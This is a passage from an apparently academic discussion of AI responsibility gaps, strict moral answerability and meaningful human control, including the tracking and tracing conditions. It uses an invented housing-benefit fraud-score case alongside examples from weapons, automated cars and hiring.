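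The problem of many hands also returns in a milder form, because all five contributors to the housing decision are plausibly entangled with it. Each has a reason to apologise, but each may wait for the others. The developer's engineer could sincerely apologise to the tenant and explain the part she knows, but she probably cannot pay for new housing or change the agency's cut-off. Goetze's proposal can provide the personal acknowledgement that an organisation finds hard to give, but the tenant still needs the organisation for most other remedies.

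### Taking responsibility at will

If each of the five waits for the others, it would help if one of them could volunteer to take responsibility. Maximilian Kiener asked in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) whether a person can make herself responsible for harm that an AI system caused merely by declaring that she is. Some declarations do change what people owe one another. A patient who consents to an operation permits the surgeon to cut her, and someone who makes a promise takes on a new duty.

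Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a military commander accept, in advance, liability to blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects this version. It is hard to see how volunteering for punishment could make anyone deserve it, any more than confessing makes an innocent person guilty. He argues instead that people can make themselves *answerable*, either before the harm or after it. Suppose the agency's director tells the tenant that she will answer for the harm the score caused. The tenant is then entitled to the director's reasons, and the director would wrong the tenant by refusing to give them.

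This power is modest, and it seems plausible because the director takes on something she can do. She can find out what happened, explain why the agency used the score, and listen. Not everyone has this power. A passer-by who declared that she would answer for the score would have nothing to tell the tenant and no standing to speak for anyone.

Its weakness is that it is voluntary. The director may prefer to say nothing, especially if her lawyers fear that a court will treat an explanation as an admission. A senior manager could also press a junior one to volunteer. The tenant would then have someone to talk to, but that person might know little and be unable to change anything.

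### Strict moral answerability

Kiener has also defended a duty to answer that does not depend on anyone volunteering, called *strict moral answerability*. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, place this duty on whoever sets an AI agent's rules. She owes reasons to the people affected because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, whether or not she was at fault.

One of their examples is a researcher whose AI agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and declines unimportant requests. Suppose it declines a student's request for a reference and the student misses a deadline. Even if the researcher wrote sensible rules and tested them carefully, she should tell the student why she let software handle such requests and what she had done to protect urgent ones. It would be odd for her to say she owes no explanation because she was not careless, since the student needs the explanation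 to find out whether she was.

The best argument for answerability without fault is probably that people often cannot know whether anyone was to blame until someone has explained what happened, so a duty to explain that began only after proof of fault would come too late. The duty is also a much lighter burden than blame or punishment. It is fair to ask a careful director for an hour of her time and an honest account of an accident, even if it would be unfair to punish her for it.

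It is hard to decide how far the duty extends. Everyone who contributed to the housing decision had an opportunity to take some further precaution. If that is enough for the duty to apply, the tenant may receive five explanations, each covering only one person's part of the work. Baum and colleagues focus on one principal who sets the rules for an agent, which works well for the researcher and her mail. In the agency, one person may have bought the system, another set the cut-off, and a third approved the system's use. Someone would first have to decide whose role makes them answerable.

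Strict answerability also involves luck. Two equally careful directors may use the same score, and only the one whose tenant loses her home has to answer for it. This seems acceptable when she only has to give an explanation, but it would be harder to accept if people treated the explanation as a confession or as grounds for dismissal.

The duty gives the tenant reasons, and perhaps an apology, but does not by itself give her money. She may also find a complete and honest answer unbearable, for example if the agency had expected a few such errors and thought the savings were worth it. She could then argue against that decision, which she could not do while she thought she had merely been unlucky.

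### Naming people before the harm

Thompson's remedy is to give named people responsibility for how an organisation works before it fails again. After a failure, an investigation should first separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation's structure. One dispute after the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows why. Richard Clarke, President Bush's counterterrorism adviser, accused senior officials of not taking the threat seriously. He also thought that the administration had downgraded his office, which had more direct access to the president under Bill Clinton. The officials were at fault if they ignored clear warnings, but replacing them would have changed little if the new arrangements kept warnings away from people who would have acted.

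Thompson would then appoint particular people to monitor the organisation's structure and culture, and either make changes or recommend them. If these overseers neglect this duty, people will know whom to blame for the neglect, even if many others contributed to the next disaster. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands, but he thinks the organisation needs new offices whose holders have the independence and information to do this work. In his view, adding the duty to existing job descriptions is not enough.

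Thompson is equally concerned with who investigates. Political calculations shaped the commission on the attacks, which had members from both parties, and many of its recommendations were ignored or weakened. He would prefer a more independent body that includes experts and ordinary citizens, and he wants its members to be accountable too.

In the housing agency, an overseer of automated decisions might have the right to see every supplier's test results, change the cut-off and suspend the score. If she never asks whether the developer tested the score on people with irregular incomes, and it harms one of them, she is at fault because her appointment gave her a duty that she failed to carry out.

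The title alone would achieve little. If the overseer can only write reports that the director ignores, the agency has mostly created someone convenient to blame. Even a conscientious overseer with real powers may miss a fault that nobody could have expected, which would leave the next tenant in the same position as the first. That tenant could at least ask the overseer for an explanation, because the overseer's job would include explaining how the system works.

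The first tenant gains less from this arrangement. An investigation may tell her what happened, and she may be glad the agency has changed, but Thompson's proposal does not provide for compensating her. It is also a remedy for organisations, and much of the housing decision was made outside the agency. The overseer cannot inspect a data supplier's records unless the agency's contracts with the supplier allow it.

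## Under what conditions is human control meaningful?

An overseer who can suspend the agency's fraud score has some control over it. But she may leave it running because she doesn't know that it fails for tenants with irregular incomes, or because she has no way to make it take evictions into account. Theories of meaningful human control try to specify what else she or the agency would need.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

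Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Article 36 started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that pressing "fire" at a computer's prompt does not count as control.

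These premises leave open what kind or degree of control would be enough. In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Roff and Moyes treated this openness as an advantage. They took "meaningful" mainly to indicate that the concept still needed a shared definition, and they thought states could agree that control was necessary before agreeing on the details.

Others proposed lists of requirements. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) named three elements:

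1. Operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have had proper training, so that control over it is effective.

Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* gives Roff and Moyes's own list, which overlaps with this one. It consists of predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, the opportunity for timely human intervention, and mechanisms for accountability.

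These lists are sensible but hard to apply to new cases, because they come without an explanation of what their items have in common. For example, a benefits agency could not tell from them whether "timely" means before the payment stops or before the claimant is evicted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for that explanation in the philosophy of free will.

### Guidance control

In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that people are morally responsible for an action if they have *guidance control* over it. Guidance control depends on the process that leads to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism.

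The mechanism must respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances it can recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. For example, a man with agoraphobia might see someone in the street whom he could easily rescue and accept that he ought to help, but stay indoors because of his phobia. Although the process that keeps him there is in his own mind, it does not respond to reasons.

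The mechanism must also be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. People make a mechanism their own by recognising, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may therefore react morally to them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she is relying on chance, so she cannot shift responsibility to the coin.

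Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory because it does not base responsibility on a special human power, which might be lost whenever a person delegates a decision to a computer. They take no side in the wider debate about free will.

Their main step is to treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. If a fraud score helps an agency decide whose payment to stop, we can ask whether the score, the staff and the procedures together respond to reasons, and whether anyone can regard the whole as their own. This extends the theory considerably. In Fischer and Ravizza's cases, one person both has the mechanism and owns it, but an agency's system could respond to a legislator's reasons while only an engineer understands how it works.

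### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn responsiveness to reasons into the *tracking condition*, which they explain with Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman is watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is close to winning. While she makes coffee, it starts to rain and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won. She returns, sees him serving at match point in the old match, and turns off the television. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief that he is this year's champion is true and she has good evidence for it, but she does not seem to know it.

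Nozick held that a person knows something only if:

1. it is true;
2. she believes it;
3. if it were false, she would not believe it;
4. if it were true, she would believe it.

The woman's belief that Federer had won was true, but she would have held it even if he had lost, so she fails the third condition.

The same test applies to machines. If a soldier uses a system to check for children near a target, it should report children if they are there and report none if they are not. It has to do so across the situations that might arise, because a good record in one set of conditions could be an accident.

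Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied only on the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To reveal the problem, a tester needs pictures that break this pattern, such as huskies in snow and wolves on grass, rather than more pictures of the same kind.

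The housing agency's fraud score could have a similar fault. Suppose most of the known fraudsters in its training data had incomes that varied from month to month, and the score came to depend on this variation. It might perform well on past cases but flag an honest tenant with irregular work as readily as a dishonest one. To detect this, the developer would have to compare the scores of honest and dishonest tenants with similarly irregular incomes.

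Tracking also requires the system to respond to people's moral reasons, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. Suppose the agency decides that it must visit families with young children before stopping their payments. If the score still triggers immediate stops for these families, the system does not track the agency's reasons, however accurately it detects fraud.

Longo (2026) calls these two parts world-tracking and reason-tracking in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response. The distinction is useful because the two can fail separately and need different repairs. A swarm that cannot recognise injured people may need better sensors. A swarm that recognises them but keeps searching a car park after the commander has decided to search a school needs a better way to receive instructions.

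Restricting where a machine is used can restore tracking, as can improving the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an automated car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. A city could give such cars separate lanes, where they would not encounter either. Similarly, the agency could use its score only for tenants with steady salaries and have caseworkers assess everyone else. This helps only if the restriction holds in practice, so a tenant who loses her steady job has to move to the other group before the agency applies the score to her again.

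### The tracing condition

Ownership becomes the *tracing condition*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of what it does.

Philosophers trace a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to several people and machines. Many modern airliners have systems that steer them away from an imminent collision, and pilots should normally defer to them in an emergency. The pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. He cannot check everything himself and relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If they failed in their duties, responsibility for an accident may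 trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to make the pilot's check possible.

This means a person can have meaningful control without being present when the machine acts. Some writers on weapons, including Peter Asaro, require an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that a commander who follows NATO's existing targeting procedures may keep sufficient control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough.

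They support this doubt by citing Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before sending out an autonomous drone. She must consider how accurate and powerful its weapons are, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have been trained. An order that makes the general responsible for all this does not give her the knowledge to judge it. She may also come to depend so much on the computer that she no longer feels responsible for what it does.

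The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the condition easier to meet, perhaps too easy. If the agency's director has a full test report in her inbox but has never opened it, she is still in a position to understand the score. She could be blamed for not reading the report, but she cannot use its contents to protect anyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing should ensure that some people are able and motivated to prevent harm, which seems to require actual understanding.

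Longo also allows an institution, rather than a person, to meet the tracing condition. This suits an agency that can combine its staff's knowledge and act on it, but would be risky where knowledge is split between departments that never share it.

### Proximal and distal reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what a system does, because several reasons can explain the same action. For example, a driver who turns the wheel to the right may want to leave the motorway, get home and be rested for work tomorrow. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes this scale as an important step in applying the concept to automated driving.

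*Proximal* reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are at one end of the scale. Plans, such as arriving home safely, are more *distal*, and social norms and values are more distal still. Distal reasons are usually more complex and further from the action in time. Different people tend to hold different kinds of reasons. Drivers have intentions and plans, for example, while a government expresses its reasons through traffic law.

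The scale helps explain what is wrong with some partly automated cars, which steer and brake by themselves but need a driver who watches the road and can take over. In 2016, a driver died when his car, in its automated mode, failed to recognise a white lorry crossing its path. The car would have slowed down if he had braked in time, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But it did not respond well enough to his intention to arrive safely. It missed the lorry, and it was not designed to check whether he was ready to take over and to stop if he was not.

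Greater automation can increase meaningful human control. A car that slows down and stops when its driver ignores several warnings gives the driver less direct control over its speed, but it serves the driver's plan to get home safely. This is one reason it can be a mistake to measure control by how often a person intervenes.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate how a car could use the scale by responding to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In an invented story, a tired driver tries to drive past an accident. His car disables the controls, pulls over and tells him to help, because he has a legal duty to do so. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend this design, and note that another rule could give drivers more freedom.

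The rule works in John's case because the more distal reason is also the more important one, but this is not always true. If he is late for a flight and wants to brake for a dog, braking conflicts with his more distal plan to reach the airport on time. The rule would keep the car moving if it were applied to these two reasons alone. It gives the right answer only if we add a norm against causing harm and place it at a more distal point on the scale than his travel plans. The scale can help designers list the relevant reasons and the people who hold them, but they need another way to decide which reasons matter most.

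### Four properties an engineer can check

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties to help design teams meet the tracking and tracing conditions. It illustrates the properties with a partly automated car and a system that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews. The hiring system, trained on current employees' interviews and performance reviews, relates facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. The employer sets the pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

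The table gives examples of questions that an engineer could ask about each property.

| Property | The car | The hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain of use | On which roads may the automation operate, and does it stay within those limits? | For which jobs is it acceptable to use the system, and did applicants have a say? |
| Compatible representations | Do the driver and the software agree on who is steering? | Do the employer, the applicants and the software mean the same thing by "teamwork"? |
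| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Does a warning leave the driver enough time to take over? | Can the employer examine the scores before choosing whom to reject? |
| Links between actions and responsible people | Can an investigator find out who approved the software for this road? | Who set the pass mark, and did they know its likely effects? |

Car makers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which an automated car is meant to work, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this domain to include the conditions in which a system morally ought to be used. We all know that people ought not to injure someone with a hammer, even though they can. The moral limits of a hiring system are less obvious, so its designers may need interviews and workshops to find out what employers and applicants consider acceptable.

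An engineer can check whether a system stays within its limits. Geofencing can keep a vehicle out of an area, and some aircraft block commands that would take them beyond their safe operating range. A limit such as "do not treat applicants unfairly" is much harder to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people to judge when a system is approaching a moral boundary, and to be free not to use it at all.

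A *representation* is a working picture of the task, the surroundings and the other participants. A car's designers have to decide whether the car only needs to register a pedestrian's position and path or also needs to estimate her age and intentions. They should then check the assumptions built into the car against how people behave. The driver needs an accurate picture too. If he thinks the car is in control while the software is relying on him, neither might brake.

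Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the third property from work by Frank Flemisch and others on how people and machines share control. It can be written as an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. The housing caseworker is responsible for confirming each stop and has the authority to refuse, but with four minutes and no missing-data warning, she has little ability to tell when she should refuse. The agency could fix this by giving her more time and information or by making her responsible for less. To check for this problem, an engineer has to measure what people can do under normal working conditions, including how their attention and skill decline when the machine does most of the work.

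The links have to work in both directions. People who make a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should be able to identify the decisions that led to any result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this two-way requirement is stricter than the original tracing condition. An engineer could test the backward link by picking a rejected applicant and trying to find out who chose the training data, who set the pass mark and who decided to use the system. The log needs to cover all these decisions, because if the housing agency records only the final click, every investigation will lead back to the caseworker.

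The forward link is harder to check, because a signature does not show that the person understood what she was signing. An engineer would have to ask the people involved what they thought they were deciding.

Calvert also describes an earlier method that scores the tracing condition in automated driving by estimating how far each person connected with the system can exert meaningful control. The score makes designs easier to compare, but its accuracy depends on the list of people and the estimates of what they can do.

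### Can a war crime be under meaningful human control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control. They imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. The attack satisfies the tracing condition because she understands the weapon and her responsibility for it. They argue that it also satisfies the tracking condition, because the weapon responds to her reasons and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to.

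Proponents of the theory reply to this objection that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. The objection may look fatal because the theory grew out of efforts to protect people from autonomous weapons, but the reply is convincing as far as responsibility is concerned. We want to say that the commander controlled the attack, because otherwise she might have an excuse. Similarly, an agency could have full control over a fraud score that it knowingly uses to take money from honest tenants.

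But the case reveals an ambiguity in the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the *relevant* human moral reasons. If the relevant reasons are those people ought to act on, such as the duty to spare civilians, the weapon fails the condition and the commander lacks meaningful control over her own crime. If they are the reasons of whoever deploys the weapon, she has control, but meeting the condition does not protect civilians.

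The best solution is probably to use two separate tests, because a system can pass either one and fail the other. We should judge the commander's responsibility by whether the weapon responded to her reasons, and judge whether anyone should be allowed to use it by whether it responds to the reasons that ought to govern its use.

### Which reasons are relevant, and how much response is enough?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can accept their account and still disagree about whether a particular system is under meaningful human control. The account does not specify which reasons are relevant, whose they are, or how reliably the system must respond to them. They think the answers depend on the context. For example, a care robot should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

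Any system that makes mistakes raises the question of how much response is enough. The housing agency's score is right about most tenants, yet most of the people it flags are honest. This might be acceptable if a flag only led to a friendly phone call, but it seems clearly unacceptable if a flag usually costs people their rent money. The error rate is the same in both cases, so we cannot judge from it alone whether the system tracks well enough.

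A defender can reply that any useful account of control must leave room for moral judgement. Traffic law, medical ethics and the laws of war already contain detailed standards, and a theory that tried to replace them would probably be worse. The account also tells designers which standards they need to supply. This reply is fair, but it limits what a company can claim. Saying that a product "is under meaningful human control" means little unless the company also states whose reasons the product responds to and what error rate the company considers acceptable.

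### Does the phrase mean too many things?

Scott Robbins (2024) argues that people use the phrase "meaningful human control" as if its meaning were obvious, though it has many possible meanings. As Liu and Xu report, he examines each of its three words. "Meaningful" can describe the person in control, who may need to be a qualified doctor, or the control itself, which may require enough time and information. It can also refer to the things that matter most in life, such as what counts as a good life. The "human" may be a designer, an operator, a government or someone affected by the system. The "control" may be over the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision about where to use the system.

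A cyclist often makes eye contact with a driver to check that he has seen her, then decides what to do. With an automated car she loses this control over her own safety, even if the person in the driver's seat can stop the car at any time. A designer who thinks only about the operator could easily overlook this loss.

Robbins wants designers to consider what control each person needs. He neither seeks one true meaning of "meaningful human control" nor suggests abandoning the phrase. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account partly does what Robbins asks, because it covers designers, operators and lawmakers as well as a system's surroundings. But it gives no control to the cyclist or the housing tenant, whose interests count only if they are among the reasons that the system tracks.

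Another response is to define the necessary control separately for each use. Calvert describes such a proposal for weapons by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. Its "if-then" rules set the kind of human control required according to a weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works. Humans might confine the weapon to a fixed area, make every critical decision themselves, or monitor it and intervene when needed. A benefits agency could likewise let its software send reminder letters unsupervised but require a conversation with the tenant before stopping a payment. Such rules would make the concept much more precise, although somebody still has to justify them.

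Longo reports that some scholars consider meaningful human control incomplete without *contestability*, the ability to challenge a system. Operators could dispute unreliable inputs, while public bodies and the people affected could question the system's purpose or point out whom it excludes. This would give the tenant some control of her own. Contestability might also improve tracking, since a successful challenge may show that the agency gave the system the wrong goal.

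The value of being able to challenge a decision depends heavily on timing. If the tenant can correct her income record before the payment stops, she may keep her home. If she can only appeal afterwards, she has to prove the agency's mistake while behind on her rent, and the people who lose most from such mistakes may be the least able to appeal.

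## Whose control counts when several people share it?

If the tenant challenges the decision, someone must take up her complaint and be able to act on it. The tracing condition seems to guarantee such a person, because it requires at least one human to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This partly solves the problem of many hands, but it leaves open which contributor that person is and how much they have to answer for.

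### What "at least one human" guarantees

Suppose one engineer at the developer fully understands the fraud score and accepts that tenants could blame her for its mistakes. That is enough for the agency's system to meet the tracing condition, even if nobody at the agency knows anything about the score. But she cannot raise the cut-off or restart a payment, and the tenant has never heard of her.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the condition to ensure that someone can take active steps to prevent harm, but their two requirements concern only understanding, not the power to act. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, interprets the condition as requiring more. He discusses the automated Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. He argues that arbitrarily naming the safety driver or a software engineer as the responsible person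 would not satisfy the condition, because that person needs suitable training and the system's design must make it feasible for her to act.

It is also unclear whether the same person has to qualify for everything a system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a link from every action of the system to at least one human, so different people could qualify for different actions. The developer might qualify for errors in the formula and the director for errors caused by the cut-off. But the tenant lost her payment because of a combination of old records, an untested score, a missing warning and a low cut-off that perhaps nobody understood.

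Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that even without responsibility gaps, we would need meaningful human control to ensure that the *correct* person has control. Requiring control by "at least one human" is too weak for this purpose, since any human in the chain would satisfy the requirement.

Tracing sometimes leads to a particular person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a philosophical example in which a captain orders a man called Jim to choose one prisoner for execution, and threatens to shoot all the prisoners if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who created the choice. The caseworker is a little like Jim, because other people designed the choice she faces. In her case, though, several people shaped it, including a supplier, an integrator, a director and whoever set the four-minute limit.

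### When knowledge and responsibility are in different places

A system can fail the tracing condition even if the people involved have the necessary understanding between them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience and overestimate the weapon. Although nobody intends to misuse it, no single person both understands its limits and expects to answer for what it does, so nobody meets the condition.

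Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. Control clearly failed in this case, but it is less clear that nobody is to blame. The programmers knew about a danger and could have asked whether the commanders knew too. If they were careless not to ask, they are at fault even though they did not feel responsible.

The weapon fails the tracing condition only on a strict reading, which requires that someone actually expects to be blamed. On a looser reading, someone need only be in a position to expect blame, as the programmers surely were.

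### Applying the conditions to the five contributors

The housing-benefit example has a similar split but involves more people. The table adds invented details about what each contributor knew. Tracking is a property of the whole system, so the table shows which of each contributor's reasons the system responds to.

| Contributor | Reasons the system responds to | What the contributor understands | Expects to answer for wrongful stops? |
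|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | None, although its old records affect who loses money | That the records are old, but not what the agency does with them | No |
| Developer | Its aim of detecting fraud | How the score works, but not how it treats irregular incomes | No, because it thinks the agency decides |
| Integrator | Its wish for a simple screen | That the warning is gone, but not which tenants needed it | No |
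| Director | Her wish to catch more fraud, but not her wish to spare honest tenants | That the score makes mistakes, but not that tenants with irregular incomes suffer most of them | Yes |
| Caseworker | Any objection she raises, though she rarely has time to find one | Very little | Yes |

Nobody meets the tracing condition on the strict reading. The three contributors who know about particular defects do not expect to answer for the result, and the two who expect to answer for it know little about the defects. On the looser reading, the developer might qualify because it could have tested the score on irregular incomes. The system would then meet the condition even though nobody ran that test.

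The caseworker's weak influence does not by itself violate the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system can meet the condition without responding to its operator's reasons, if it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of other people in the chain, such as legislators. The more serious failure is that the score responds poorly to whether a tenant is entitled to the money.

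An agency could discover such a split before anyone is harmed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a preprint about AI systems that write software, suggests interviewing the people involved and treating inconsistent answers as evidence that they lack a shared understanding of who is responsible for what. For example, if the developer thinks the agency checks irregular incomes and the director thinks the developer did, asking both of them would reveal the misunderstanding.

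### Whose reasons should the system track?

The contributors may also want different things. The developer wants to sell a score that catches a lot of fraud, the agency wants to save money, the caseworker wants to avoid hurting tenants, and a regulator wants the agency to obey the law. According to Kozlovski, a primary challenge for the tracking condition is deciding whose reasons a system should track and what to do when those reasons conflict.

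Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a partial answer for automated cars. A car should always follow the official traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them. Putting public rules before private wishes works well on the road, where the law is detailed. It helps less when a benefits law requires an agency to stop fraud and to pay everyone who is entitled, but doesn't specify how many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable.

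Engineers can at least detect some of these conflicts. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes software that monitors how well a vehicle's behaviour fits the reasons of several stakeholders and prompts a new decision when the fit becomes too poor. The paper leaves how to weigh conflicting reasons to future work. Such software could help by flagging problems, but somebody still has to decide what the vehicle should do.

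Kozlovski also points out that reasons may not single out one best option, even after careful weighing. Suppose one cut-off wrongly stops 50 more payments a year than another, but catches £200,000 more fraud. Reasonable people might find neither cut-off better overall. A score could respond to all the relevant reasons with either cut-off, so the tracking condition does not settle the choice. The agency still needs someone to make and defend it.

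Letting everyone participate does not guarantee that a system will respond to what they say. According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that users' participation is not enough for meaningful human control if a system accepts only the preferences it can recognise and excludes other experiences and values. For example, a tenant might complete an online form that asks for their monthly salary but have no way to explain the most important fact, that their income changes every week.

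### Reasons that count and reasons that move people

Veluwenkamp thinks much of the literature tracks the wrong kind of reason. A *motivating* reason is what someone acts on, while a *normative* reason is a fact that really counts for or against an action. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. People can get the facts wrong, as Alida did, or fail to see that a fact matters.

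Work on the tracking condition has often focused on intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this conflicts with Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, from which the condition comes. That theory has to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction is not in control. She acts on a motivating reason, since she wants a high and believes the drug will produce it, so she would be in control if control required only a response to such reasons. But she cannot respond to the fact that her life would be better if she stopped.

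The same problem can arise for the agency. Suppose the director believes that an irregular income is a sign of fraud, and the score flags tenants whose income is irregular. The score tracks her motivating reason perfectly, but her belief is false, and honest tenants lose money they are entitled to. On Veluwenkamp's view the score fails the tracking condition, which seems right.

His view makes it harder to use tracking to find out who is responsible, as some proponents have done. He quotes Calvert and colleagues, who wrote in a 2018 paper that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does if it fully responds to their intentions. Normative reasons, unlike intentions, may not belong to particular people. If you should visit your mother because she is *your* mother, the reason is *agent-relative*. If you should visit her only because it would make someone happy, the reason is *agent-neutral*,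 and a stranger's happiness would count just as much. Classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to maximise happiness, treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp's argument runs as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part, because the reasons a system tracks do not belong to one person rather than another.
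4. The account is therefore incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

For example, the risk that the tenant will lose her home counts against stopping her payment, whoever is considering it. If the score responded to this risk, we could not tell whether it was tracking the developer's reason, the director's or the caseworker's. A utilitarian could reply that people have different options even if they share all their reasons, since only the director can raise the cut-off. This is true, but it identifies the responsible person by her powers rather than by whose reasons the system tracks.

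Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. Proponents could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, or return to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. He prefers the third, which is to stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility and use only the tracing condition. A commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack would still be responsible, because she understands the weapon and knows that others may blame her. But in the housing agency's case, this solution relies on a condition that any one person in the chain can satisfy.

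### Do roles make the reasons personal?

Baum and colleagues agree that the reasons must be normative, but argue that a person's roles can make those reasons her own. In their example, an AI agent handles a research leader's mail. She must keep manuscripts confidential as a member of her institution and make time for students as their supervisor. Perhaps everyone has some reason to respect confidentiality, but she includes it in her instructions to the agent because of her position. An agent that responds to these instructions is therefore tracking *her* reasons.

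Roles also help with the housing decision. The developer's role gives it a duty to test the score, and the director's role gives her a duty to consider honest tenants when she sets the cut-off. Baum and colleagues think role obligations come from a person's position and not from a contract, so a narrower job description would not remove either duty. A surgeon, for example, has to guard against harming her patients even if her contract doesn't mention it.

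But Baum and colleagues limit their reply to systems that track the reasons of a principal in a particular role. They set aside systems with several principals or an institution as principal. The housing agency is an institution, and several people shape what its system does. Their roles overlap, since both the director and the caseworker plausibly have a duty to prevent wrongful stops. It may also be nobody's role to ask what effect old records have on an untested score.

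Baum and colleagues argue that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's, so a principal and a software provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. They think the main risk is then having too many answerable people, so that someone has to decide whom the victim should ask first. Their view of responsibility is convincing for explanations, because one person's explanation does not make another's unnecessary. It does not determine how to divide the cost of finding the tenant a new home, which they treat as a separate question.

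### One role or several people together?

The agency could repair the split between knowledge and responsibility by giving one role both, along with the authority to act. When someone has responsibility without control, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests moving the responsibility to whoever already holds the controls. The director, not the caseworker, would then answer for wrongful stops. She would also need the test results and the power to suspend the score. A major advantage is that the tenant would know whom to ask.

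It would also require the director to understand statistics, data quality, benefits law and the caseworkers' daily routine. If she overlooked a problem, nobody else would have the job of noticing it. Some of the necessary information and controls would remain with other firms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that governing such chains effectively depends on giving organisations further down the chain the technical means to monitor or override the system.

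Making one person officially answerable for everything could also bring back the split that the agency wanted to repair. The engineers may stop worrying about how the agency uses the score, just as the programmers stopped worrying about how the commanders used the weapon.

Alternatively, several people could satisfy the tracing condition jointly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition does not allow this because it requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Their advice to designers comes closer to allowing it, since they want people throughout the chain to be capable of their tasks and aware of their responsibility.

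A joint condition must require more than that the group's members together have all the necessary understanding. The programmers and commanders already meet that requirement, and their weapon is still not under meaningful human control. They would also have to tell one another what they know and agree on who will act on it, and at least one of them would need the power to stop the system.

In the housing agency, the supplier would tell the developer how old the records are. The developer would test the score on records that old and report that it is unreliable for tenants with irregular incomes. The integrator would display a warning, the director would exempt these tenants from automatic flags, and the caseworker would know what to do if a warning appeared anyway. None of them would have to understand the whole system.

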